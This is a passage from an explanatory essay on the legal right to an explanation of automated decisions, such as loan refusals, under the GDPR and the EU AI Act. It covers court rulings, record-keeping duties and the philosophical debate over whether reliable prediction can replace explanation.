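OpenAI chose to let outside investigators read its agents' transcripts, and it set the terms. Someone who is refused a loan can't negotiate that kind of access, so what she learns depends largely on what the law requires the lender to tell her. For a lender operating in the European Union, most of those requirements come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

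### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation that holds personal data must tell people if it makes automated decisions about them. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, such as the moving date on the applicant's form, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as the credit bureau's file. Article 15 lets the applicant ask for the information herself, including after a decision. All three articles require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

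Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. It works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

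None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. Recital 71, a paragraph in the regulation's preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and creates no duty by itself.

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation of a specific decision. Metikoš (2025), in the Dutch case note *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, describes their argument as textual. Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which apply before the organisation has decided anything. Nobody can explain a decision that hasn't been made yet, so the shared wording would have to mean general information about how the system works. On this view, the lender would only have to tell every applicant that it considers payment history and time at an address.

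Many legal scholars disagreed with this argument. Its weak point is that an applicant can make an Article 15 request after a refusal, when there is a decision to explain. She would also struggle to contest the refusal with only a description that applied equally to every other applicant.

### SCHUFA and the meaning of a decision

A lender that buys its scores from a credit bureau may not know how the bureau calculated them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German bureau SCHUFA.

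A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself count as a decision under Article 22.

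The CJEU held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision by producing a score when a lender "draws strongly" on that score. It considered the word "decision" broad enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA plainly calculated its scores automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan in almost all cases. The ban therefore applies to such scoring unless the bureau can use one of the exceptions.

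The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to give the person information would fall only on the bank, which would not have the information the bureau held.

The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance is enough. A bank that refuses 95% of people with low scores surely draws strongly on the scores, but it is less clear whether one that refuses 60% does.

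The invented lender calculates its own scores, so it both holds the information and makes the decision. It might instead argue that its refusal was not "solely" automated because Employee 12 confirmed it, but that probably wouldn't work, since he spent only six seconds on it. According to a Dutch government statement to parliament (the Staten-Generaal), the SCHUFA judgment covers cases where a person formally makes the final decision but the outcome depends mainly on the score. Metikoš also cites a 2024 ruling by an Amsterdam court that people's involvement in designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions.

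If Employee 12 had instead spent 20 minutes on the file and sometimes overruled the model, Article 22 would probably not apply. In cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also limited the right to information about a system's logic to fully automated decisions. Metikoš notes that the words "at least in those cases" in Article 15 allow a broader reading. If the court's reading is right, a lender can explain less to the applicant about the score when its staff are more involved in the decision, even though they relied on that score.

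### A phone contract for €10 a month

The dispute over the right to an explanation reached the CJEU after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, adds that her credit score was good, so she had reason to ask how the company had reached this result.

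An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither giving a woman meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision about her nor adequately explaining why it couldn't. The ruling was final, but the court responsible for enforcing it didn't know what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release issued with the judgment on 27 February, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Metikoš writes that the court held that the right to this information exists mainly to let people contest automated decisions, which they can do only if they have a real right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. He concludes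 that the court rejected the position of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi.

The words "actually applied" exclude reasons that merely sound plausible. If the allegations against Earnest are true, its substitute reasons would not have met this standard. A lender that sent applicants a language model's own account of its reasoning would also risk failing it, because that account may not match what the model did.

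The court suggested counterfactuals as one way to explain a decision. According to the press release, it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is not a general requirement, and a counterfactual may not be enough by itself. If the lender told the refused applicant only that she would have got the loan after 12 months at her address, she wouldn't find out about the missed payment, which she says isn't hers.

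Handing over the algorithm is not enough either, because a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Metikoš objects that technical information of no use to the customer may be very useful to a computer scientist criticising the system on her behalf. The court did not forbid companies to disclose their formulas, but a company that wants to keep one secret can now argue that its customers wouldn't understand it. The customer then has to trust that the company's plain-language account is correct.

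A company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer can see. National law can't impose a general ban on access to information that involves trade secrets. A European court in the position of the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Loomis* could therefore at least look at the secret method.

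Metikoš doubts that this will work well in practice. Data protection authorities are already overloaded, and a company could use the procedure to delay every request, so that only the most patient people got an explanation. He points out that Dutch courts had rarely accepted trade secrecy as an excuse before the judgment. Twitter, Uber and Ola all failed with arguments based on trade secrets or other people's privacy, although the bank Bunq succeeded by arguing that an explanation would help people evade its fraud checks. His worry about delay is reasonable, since OQ complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018 and was still waiting in December 2023, when the CJEU sent her case back to Wiesbaden.

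### The Dutch draft guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidance on 21 April 2026 intended to turn these principles into practical instructions. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises it in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The draft distinguishes general explanations from personal ones.

Everyone gets the general explanation, usually before the decision, for example in a privacy statement next to the application form. It describes the process, the categories of data the organisation may use and the overall weight of each factor. A person who asks afterwards gets the personal explanation. It must cover the data used as factors in her case, how much each counted, any intermediate results such as a score, and how the data led to the outcome. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining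 automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the organisation normally has a month to reply and can take two more in complex cases.

The AP recommends presenting the explanation in layers, with the decision, the person's rights and the most relevant data at the top and the details a click away. Its draft also advises against jargon such as "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1", and suggests that the lender instead write that the amount requested was the most important factor in the refusal. In the 2024 case that Metikoš cites, the Amsterdam court found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear.

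In one case from the draft, a lender automatically refused a Finnish man a loan, and he asked why. The explanation of his case showed that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A general statement that the lender considered "demographic data" would not have told him that.

The AP places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. Its example of an insightful model is a formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. Larger rule systems and regressions are harder to follow, but an organisation may be able to make them transparent with SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals. According to PPC Land, the draft cites a study which found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it, so organisations may have to supplement them.

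The AP knows of no adequate technique for explaining the decisions of opaque models, such as large neural networks. An organisation that wants to use such a model must work out in advance whether it will be able to explain the model's decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using these models are unlikely to meet their duties under the GDPR.

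In a separate section of the draft on language models, the AP says that asking a model to explain itself doesn't produce a valid explanation, because the model can't inspect its own weights or training. In the AP's example, reported by PPC Land, a model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9 may add that 3 times 3 is 9. This is true and shows that the answer is right, but it doesn't describe how the model got there. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds two numbers supports the AP's position.

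Lawyers writing on the legal website Mondaq call this one of the strictest positions so far, because it may make lawful automated decisions with an opaque language model practically impossible. They point out that laws on automated decisions generally don't require source code, weights or a perfect reconstruction of every step. A company can still explain what data it used, which policies and model version applied, how it tested the model and when a person can review the result.

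All of that would be useful to the applicant, but none of it would explain how her own data led to the refusal, which is what the CJEU requires. The AP's draft seems closer to the judgment, but it is only a regulator's opinion, and a court could decide that a partial explanation of a language model's decision is enough.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. According to the notice for a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP planned to publish the guidance later in the year. Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists no step after the consultation, so the text appears to still be a draft.

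### A letter to the refused applicant

The lender's original letter gave both marks as reasons for the refusal. A fuller explanation might read as follows.

> We refused the loan you applied for on 3 March. A computer program made this decision, and an employee confirmed it without reviewing your file. The program estimated a 30% chance that you would repay, and we refuse anyone below 40%. Two facts lowered your score. The credit bureau reported a missed payment, and you moved to your current address on 1 July, eight months before you applied. We count anything under 12 months as a short stay. An applicant with neither a missed payment nor a short stay scores 70%. A missed payment takes off 20 points, a short stay takes off 5, and having both takes off another 15. You would have scored 50% with only the missed payment and 65% with only the short stay, and either score would have been enough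 for a loan. If either fact is wrong, you can tell us and we will recalculate your score. You can also ask an employee to reconsider the decision, give us your point of view, contest the result, complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

The letter would very probably satisfy the CJEU. It identifies the data and explains how the lender used them, and it includes counterfactuals that show her what would have changed the result. It also discloses the whole scoring formula, but with only two inputs the formula is short enough for most people to follow. If the lender considered the penalties a trade secret, it would have to make that argument to the authority or a court.

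It also contains what the AP wants in a personal explanation, including the weights and the score, and avoids the words the Amsterdam court found unclear. The AP might prefer the last paragraph nearer the top and the arithmetic on a second page. The general explanation is missing, but the applicant should have received that before she applied.

A shorter letter could state only that she would have got the loan with one mark instead of two. This might satisfy the CJEU, but it would omit the weights and the score that the AP asks for. The lender could also replace the third paragraph with Shapley values, which would count as weights but are easy to misread.

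The lender might be reluctant to admit that its employee didn't review the file. But if it wrote that "our team has carefully considered your application", the six seconds in its own records would contradict that claim. The letter doesn't explain why an applicant with both marks loses another 15 points, or show that 30% is an accurate estimate. Neither the CJEU nor the AP clearly requires the lender to do either, so she could contest the extra penalty but would have little evidence against it.

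The task is much harder with a realistic model. With 200 inputs, the lender would have to choose which ones to mention, and different explanation methods might give it different lists. If a language model had recommended the refusal, the lender could write the first and last paragraphs but would have no weights to report in between. It could report how often the recommendation changed when it reran the model without the missed payment, but that would probably not be a sufficient explanation under the AP's draft.

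### The fine against Uber

A good explanation doesn't make an unlawful decision lawful. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000, both for making fully automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about the practice (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

Uber's system automatically deactivated a driver's account temporarily if Uber suspected the driver of fraud or if his customer reviews were too low. If his reviews stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive, so the effect on them was clearly significant.

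The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents that took place between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights organisation passed the complaints to the country's data protection authority, and the AP took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The AP found that Uber had violated Articles 13 and 22. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine. No court has made a final ruling yet.

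### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A loan applicant would therefore ask the lender, even if another company had built the model.

The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, which includes credit scoring. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

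The most important difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. If Employee 12 had studied the file for 20 minutes and then refused the loan partly because of the score, Article 86 could entitle the applicant to an explanation even though Article 22 of the GDPR probably wouldn't apply. But Article 86 covers only systems on the Annex III list, whereas the GDPR covers any automated decision that is important enough, even one made by a simple program that isn't AI.

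Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so an applicant who receives a fully automated refusal would use the GDPR.

Nobody yet knows how detailed an explanation of the "main elements" has to be. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. BEUC would include the system's purpose, the specific data and how they led to the outcome, which is close to the AP's idea of a personal explanation. A company could read "main elements" more narrowly and describe only the system's part in the process. Metikoš fears that Article 86 will be a fairly weak tool if courts interpret it as restrictively as he thinks the CJEU interpreted the GDPR.

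### When does Article 86 take effect?

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in summer 2026 with a law known as the AI Omnibus. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material |
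| 2 December 2027 | Classification rules and duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery |

The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and its starting date was 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

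A refused applicant could argue that she already has the right, because Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring. The lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, and that those rules will exempt some listed systems. Both readings are arguable, and the published timetable doesn't settle which is correct. Until a court or the legislature does, she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. The question matters mostly to people whose cases an employee actually decided with an AI system's help, because the GDPR already covers fully automated refusals.

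The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may change too. The Digital Omnibus, the broader package of proposals that included the AI Omnibus, would alter them. The Dutch government warned in late 2025 that some of the amendments went beyond simplification and threatened core principles of data protection. In April 2026, PPC Land described the negotiations as contested. A draft Dutch rule for financial companies would repeat the existing rights in slightly different words, including a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation". A comment in the government's Officiële bekendmakingen (official publications) describes the two versions as equivalent in substance.

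### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but has since relaxed them. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances, except where they involve especially sensitive data. An EU organisation still has to fit its automated decision into one of the exceptions to a ban.

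The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, still expects employers to tell job applicants how they use automated decisions and to explain the right to challenge a decision or ask for human review. Its draft guidance, which was open for consultation until 29 May 2026, suggests that general information or a link to another company's privacy policy is unlikely to be enough.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles people to the reasons for a credit refusal, whether or not a computer was involved. Earnest's refusal letters gave such reasons. A list of reasons gives the applicant less information than the CJEU requires, because it need not include how the lender used her data.

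Broader rules on automated decisions take effect in California, Colorado and Connecticut in 2027. California will require organisations to tell people before they use such a system and to answer requests for information about it. People will also be able to opt out, except from some uses in hiring and assigning work. An employer loses the hiring exception if its tool discriminates or has nothing to do with the applicant's ability to do the job. Colorado's law replaces its repealed AI Act, and Connecticut's law concerns employment.

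These rules differ on how much human involvement exempts a decision, for example when a program scores job applicants and an employee makes the final choice.

| Law | The employee approves every score unread | The employee studies each file and sometimes disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Usually doesn't apply |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Adds little to the GDPR | Applies once it has effect |
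| California | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Colorado and Connecticut | Apply | Apply if the score has enough influence on the decision |

California counts human review only if the reviewer examines the output, knows how to use it and has the authority to change the decision. Lawyers writing on Mondaq add that if the reviewer has never departed from the system's recommendation, a regulator may infer that he approves its recommendations without really reviewing them. An employer could therefore avoid California's rules by having a trained employee review the output with the authority to change the decision, but in Colorado or Connecticut the same review might not exempt the employer.

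## What records does the law require?

The lender could give the refused applicant an exact account of her score because it had kept a detailed record of her case. The EU's AI Act will require records of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. But these records are mainly meant to help companies and regulators supervise a system, so a lender might keep every required record and still be unable to reconstruct one applicant's refusal.

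Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market. The invented lender built the model it uses, so it is both the provider and the deployer.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into use |
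| Automatic logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Provider, if it controls them | Six months |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Deployer, if it controls them | Six months |

### Documents about the system

The provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and logging. The July amendments let slightly larger companies use a simplified version previously reserved for small and medium-sized ones. The provider must also keep the documents on its quality management system, which includes testing and data management.

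If the lender put its system into use in January 2028, it would have to keep these documents until January 2038. They would help a court decide whether the lender had tested the model properly and whether its staff could overrule it. But the ten years start when the system goes into use, not when it makes a decision, so the lender could discard the documents soon after refusing someone a loan in the tenth year.

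Article 18 lists only documents, so the lender could delete model version 7 itself and make a replay impossible.

These articles give the applicant no right to see the documents. A regulator can demand them from the provider under Article 21, along with any logs the provider controls, but must keep them confidential. The applicant has to rely on the GDPR for information about her own case.

### What does Article 12 require a system to log?

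A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must cover events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, including to fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
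- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

The article states these purposes but leaves the provider to work out which events serve them. *Record-keeping*, a practical guide from the appliedAI Institute, confirms that the Act doesn't specify what data to record and advises developers to decide based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Logs for these systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

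Suppose the lender reads Article 12 narrowly and logs only the time of each application, the model version and any error message, plus each day's average score and refusal rate. The lender would notice if refusals suddenly doubled, so the log is of some use for all three purposes. The table compares this log with the lender's full decision record. The last column shows what the lender would have to log if something like the biometric list applied to loans, with the credit bureau's file as the reference database and a refusal in place of a match.

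| Field in the full record | Narrow log | Biometric list |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the application | Yes | Yes |
| Missed payment and moving date | No | Yes |
| Conversion of the date into a "short" stay | No | No |
| Model version | Yes | No |
| Score | Only a daily average | No |
| Threshold and rule | No | No |
| Employee who confirmed the refusal | No | Yes |
| Letter | No | No |

An investigator could learn from the narrow log that version 7 was running on 3 March and reported no error. That would be true but unhelpful, because nothing had malfunctioned and the model had subtracted the penalties as it had learned to. The biometric list, the most detailed in the Act, would preserve the applicant's data but not the score or the threshold.

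A regulator could reasonably read Article 12 more broadly. The article requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and the purpose of a credit score is to help decide about individual people. If the lender records only daily averages, it also can't monitor whether the model treats some groups unfairly. The broader reading seems better, but the duty doesn't apply yet, so no court has had reason to enforce it.

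*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that a log of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough when people and AI systems make decisions together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out, and such a log might not show, for example, that Employee 12 spent six seconds on the file.

### The unfinished logging standard

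Companies usually look to technical standards to find out what a broad legal duty means in practice. The main standard for AI system logging is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that a European one, EN 18229-1, will refer to. If the EU formally accepts EN 18229-1, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reported that month that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If it appears on time, companies will have less than six months to adopt it before the duties begin.

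*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. Under the draft, a system would log events during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The required details mostly concern faults, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and how the system recovered. The draft also calls for times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. It includes a sample data structure but doesn't require a particular one.

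This would be very useful to an engineer investigating a crash. It is less suited to the refused applicant's case, which involved no such fault. Employee 12 confirmed the model's recommendation without intervening, so the six seconds he took may not trigger an entry. A lender could include its full decision record in a log based on the draft, but nothing in the summary indicates that it would have to.

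### Six months is shorter than most disputes

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant on 3 March 2028. The six-month minimum would allow it to delete the log on 3 September. But under the German Civil Code, most ordinary claims expire three years after the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the relevant facts. If the applicant knew them in 2028, she could sue until the end of 2031, more than three years after the lender could have deleted the log.

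Disputes often take years. OQ's complaint about SCHUFA was still unresolved after five years, and the French drivers' complaints that led to Uber's fine in 2026 concerned incidents from as early as 2018. In either case, a company that kept its logs for only six months would have had no logs of the disputed decisions left to show the regulator.

Six months is a minimum, and the Act also requires the period to be appropriate to the system's purpose. A lender that uses a system to decide on loans should arguably keep its logs for as long as the people it refuses can sue. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require longer. Employers have only the general rule to follow, so a refused job applicant may be less well protected than a refused borrower.

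The GDPR, by contrast, forbids organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it, and data protection law overrides the AI Act's retention periods where the two conflict. But the GDPR sets no fixed period, and it lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims. The lender could therefore justify keeping the applicant's decision record until the end of 2031, but would find it much harder to justify keeping every applicant's bank statements indefinitely. The draft logging standard similarly reserves long-term storage for logs that a company needs for regulatory or legal purposes.

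The conflict is therefore smaller than it looks, though a lender that doesn't want the evidence could still delete it after six months and cite privacy. An applicant who acts early can use the GDPR to request a copy of her data and to require the lender to keep data she needs for a legal claim. But neither right helps someone who first suspects a problem a year later.

### Three ways for a decision to fail

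Different failures can leave someone without a satisfactory account of an automated decision, though people tend to blame the black box. The lender might have lost the applicant's file, which is a failure of records and the only one of the three failures described here that better logs would fix. It might have the file but be unable to explain why the two marks together took an extra 15 points off her score, which is a failure of explanation. Or it might have a perfect record and a clear explanation, but of a senseless rule, such as refusing everyone born on a Tuesday.

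Three court cases show how easily people confuse the failures. None involved a language model, and two depended on fairly simple checks.

### Teachers who couldn't verify their scores

From 2011 to 2015 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. The software divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and used the resulting index to sort teachers into five bands. Suppose a data-entry mistake lowered a teacher's result from −2.7 to −3, with a standard error of 1.4. Her index would be −2.14, which is in the lowest band, when it should have been −1.93, which is one band higher.

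Houston teachers had no way to find mistakes in their evaluation scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal district court in Texas found that SAS, the company that calculated the scores, kept its code secret even from the school district, which neither checked the scores nor hired anyone else to check them. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Even when someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct the score.

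In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The union's president identified 12 members whose contracts he said the district had terminated for low scores, though all 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts before formal proceedings.

The union and several teachers argued that this violated their constitutional right to due process, which includes being told the reason for a dismissal in enough detail to point out any error. The district asked the judge to reject the claims without a trial, so it had to show no genuine dispute about the important facts. The teachers had to show that the scores posed a realistic threat to their jobs, but they did not have to prove that any particular score was wrong, which would have been impossible without the code and data.

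The judge found that the evidence "amply supports" the teachers' claim about verification and let it proceed, but ruled for the district on other parts of the case. The two sides settled in October 2017, so he never finally decided whether the system was unconstitutional, and there was no appeal on that question. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 in legal fees (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, 2017).

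The main problem was lack of access to records. The teachers knew roughly how the model worked, and a better explanation of it would not have revealed a wrong test score. They needed someone independent to rerun the calculation with the right data. The judge separated this from the question of whether EVAAS measured good teaching at all.

Under the AI Act, a regulator could have demanded SAS's documentation and any logs the company controlled. This might have exposed some errors, but a teacher would still have depended on the regulator to investigate.

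### A tax authority that had to prove what misled it

The Houston teachers lacked information about someone else's system. Denmark's tax authority, known as SKAT, had trouble proving what had happened inside its own.

Between 2012 and 2015 SKAT paid out about DKK 12.1 billion (£1.4 billion) on more than 4,000 claims for dividend tax refunds. The claims arose from share trades timed around dividends, which made it unclear who owned the shares. SKAT sued dozens of people and companies in London, alleging they had tricked it into paying.

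The Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025) summarises the judgment of 2 October 2025. The judge found that none of the refund claims was valid under Danish law, so the tax administration (SKAT) could have refused them all. But every legal claim SKAT brought required proof that specific false statements had misled it into paying. The judge found that for the most part the defendants had not made the alleged statements, and that in any case the statements had not misled SKAT. SKAT's controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", and the traders had exploited them.

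Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) describes the process as largely automated, though the summary doesn't mention automation. If a claim arrived on the correct form, SKAT paid it without meaningfully checking whether it was true. The employee who handled the claims did not have to analyse their contents, so SKAT could not show that he had relied on them.

SKAT could still have argued that the system itself relied on the statements. English law allows this argument, called systemic reliance, if the designers built the system to produce certain results on the basis that whoever supplied the information was telling the truth. According to Dechert, SKAT offered no evidence that it had designed its system this way.

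A careless organisation can still win a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation if it proves that a lie caused it to pay. The court stated that a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that the victim should have spotted the fraud, so Dechert's conclusion that an inadequate automated system will defeat such a claim is too strong.

Better records probably would not have saved SKAT either. Design documents would have helped only if they described a process that depended on whether the claims were true. If the process paid anyone who filled in the form correctly, an accurate record would have supported the defendants. The weak rule for paying refunds therefore seems to have mattered more than any missing log. SKAT has permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027.

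A lender could face the same problem if a borrower lied about her income and then defaulted. The lender could rerun the application with her true income to show that the lie had misled it. A drop in her score from 0.45 to 0.35, below the threshold of 0.40, would be good evidence that the lie got her the loan. If the score stayed the same, the lender would struggle to claim that its system had relied on the false figure. Records of decisions can therefore protect the organisation that keeps them, which gives it a reason to keep more than the law requires.

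### Grants refused because of any bank deposit

South Africa introduced a monthly grant for people with no income in May 2020. It is worth R370 (about US$23). Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, says rules adopted in April 2022 required people to apply online and often made the results of automated checks final. The government compared applicants' details with its databases and looked for deposits in their bank accounts. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, though this doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes.

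Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in court with sworn statements from 79 applicants. They had to show that the rules limited constitutional rights, such as the right to social assistance, but did not need to reconstruct each refusal. The state then had to justify those limits.

The organisations won their case, *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), in the Gauteng High Court. EWN's *Court rules SASSA's 2023 regulations limiting access to SRD grant unconstitutional* (2025) reports that the judge struck down the online-only requirement and the definitions of income and financial support. He also found the rules authorising the bank and database checks invalid. According to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), he criticised the outdated databases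 and required the government to let people submit new evidence when they appeal.

Suppose a woman borrows R400 from her sister, who pays it into her account. The program treats the deposit as income and refuses her the grant. Even if it logged every step and gave her the exact reason, she would still get nothing, because the rule counts a loan as income.

Now suppose a man lost his job a year ago, but a government database still lists him as employed. The rule applied to his case might be sensible, but a log of the decision would preserve the database's mistake. He would need current data and a chance to prove that he was out of work. If the appeal didn't allow new evidence, he could learn of the error from a clear explanation and still be unable to correct it.

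The AI Act would not fully solve his problem either. Article 26 requires a deployer that controls the input data to make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative, but it doesn't mention whether each person's data are up to date. The GDPR does require personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. For someone refused because of an old database entry, that duty is probably more useful than any of the Act's logging rules.

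The ruling is not final. The High Court gave the government permission to appeal, according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) lists the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing for 25 August 2026.

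## When is reliable prediction enough?

The woman whose sister lent her R400 needed a different decision, so a clear explanation would not have helped her. Philosophers disagree about whether people would still need explanations if a system decided nearly every case correctly. Several think a good track record is often enough, especially in medicine. Others think an institution can owe people an explanation even when its decision is right.

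### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for reliability in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Meanwhile, some treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

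London concluded that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque model finds 95 of every 100 cancers on scans and an interpretable one finds 92, a hospital that chooses the interpretable model will miss 300 more cancers in every 10,000.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a model's benefits depend on what doctors and patients do with its output, and that doctors may reasonably prefer a system they can interpret. If doctors followed up 90% of the opaque model's findings but 98% of the interpretable one's, they would treat 8,550 of the 10,000 patients with the first and about 9,020 with the second. Choosing the more accurate model would then lead to more deaths. These percentages are invented, and a hospital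 would have to observe its own doctors to find the real ones.

The comparison with drugs is also incomplete, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a test on old records measures only how accurately a model labels them. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk passed that kind of test. Trusting a model as doctors trust lithium would require a trial in which some patients' doctors used the model and others' didn't. London's argument is convincing for models that have been through such a trial, but many models have not been tested this way.

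### Trusting the process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend opaque models with a different argument. They describe transparency as a second program meant to show how the first one works. But the user then has to trust the second program, which may ignore important variables or group cases misleadingly, so the problem of trust remains.

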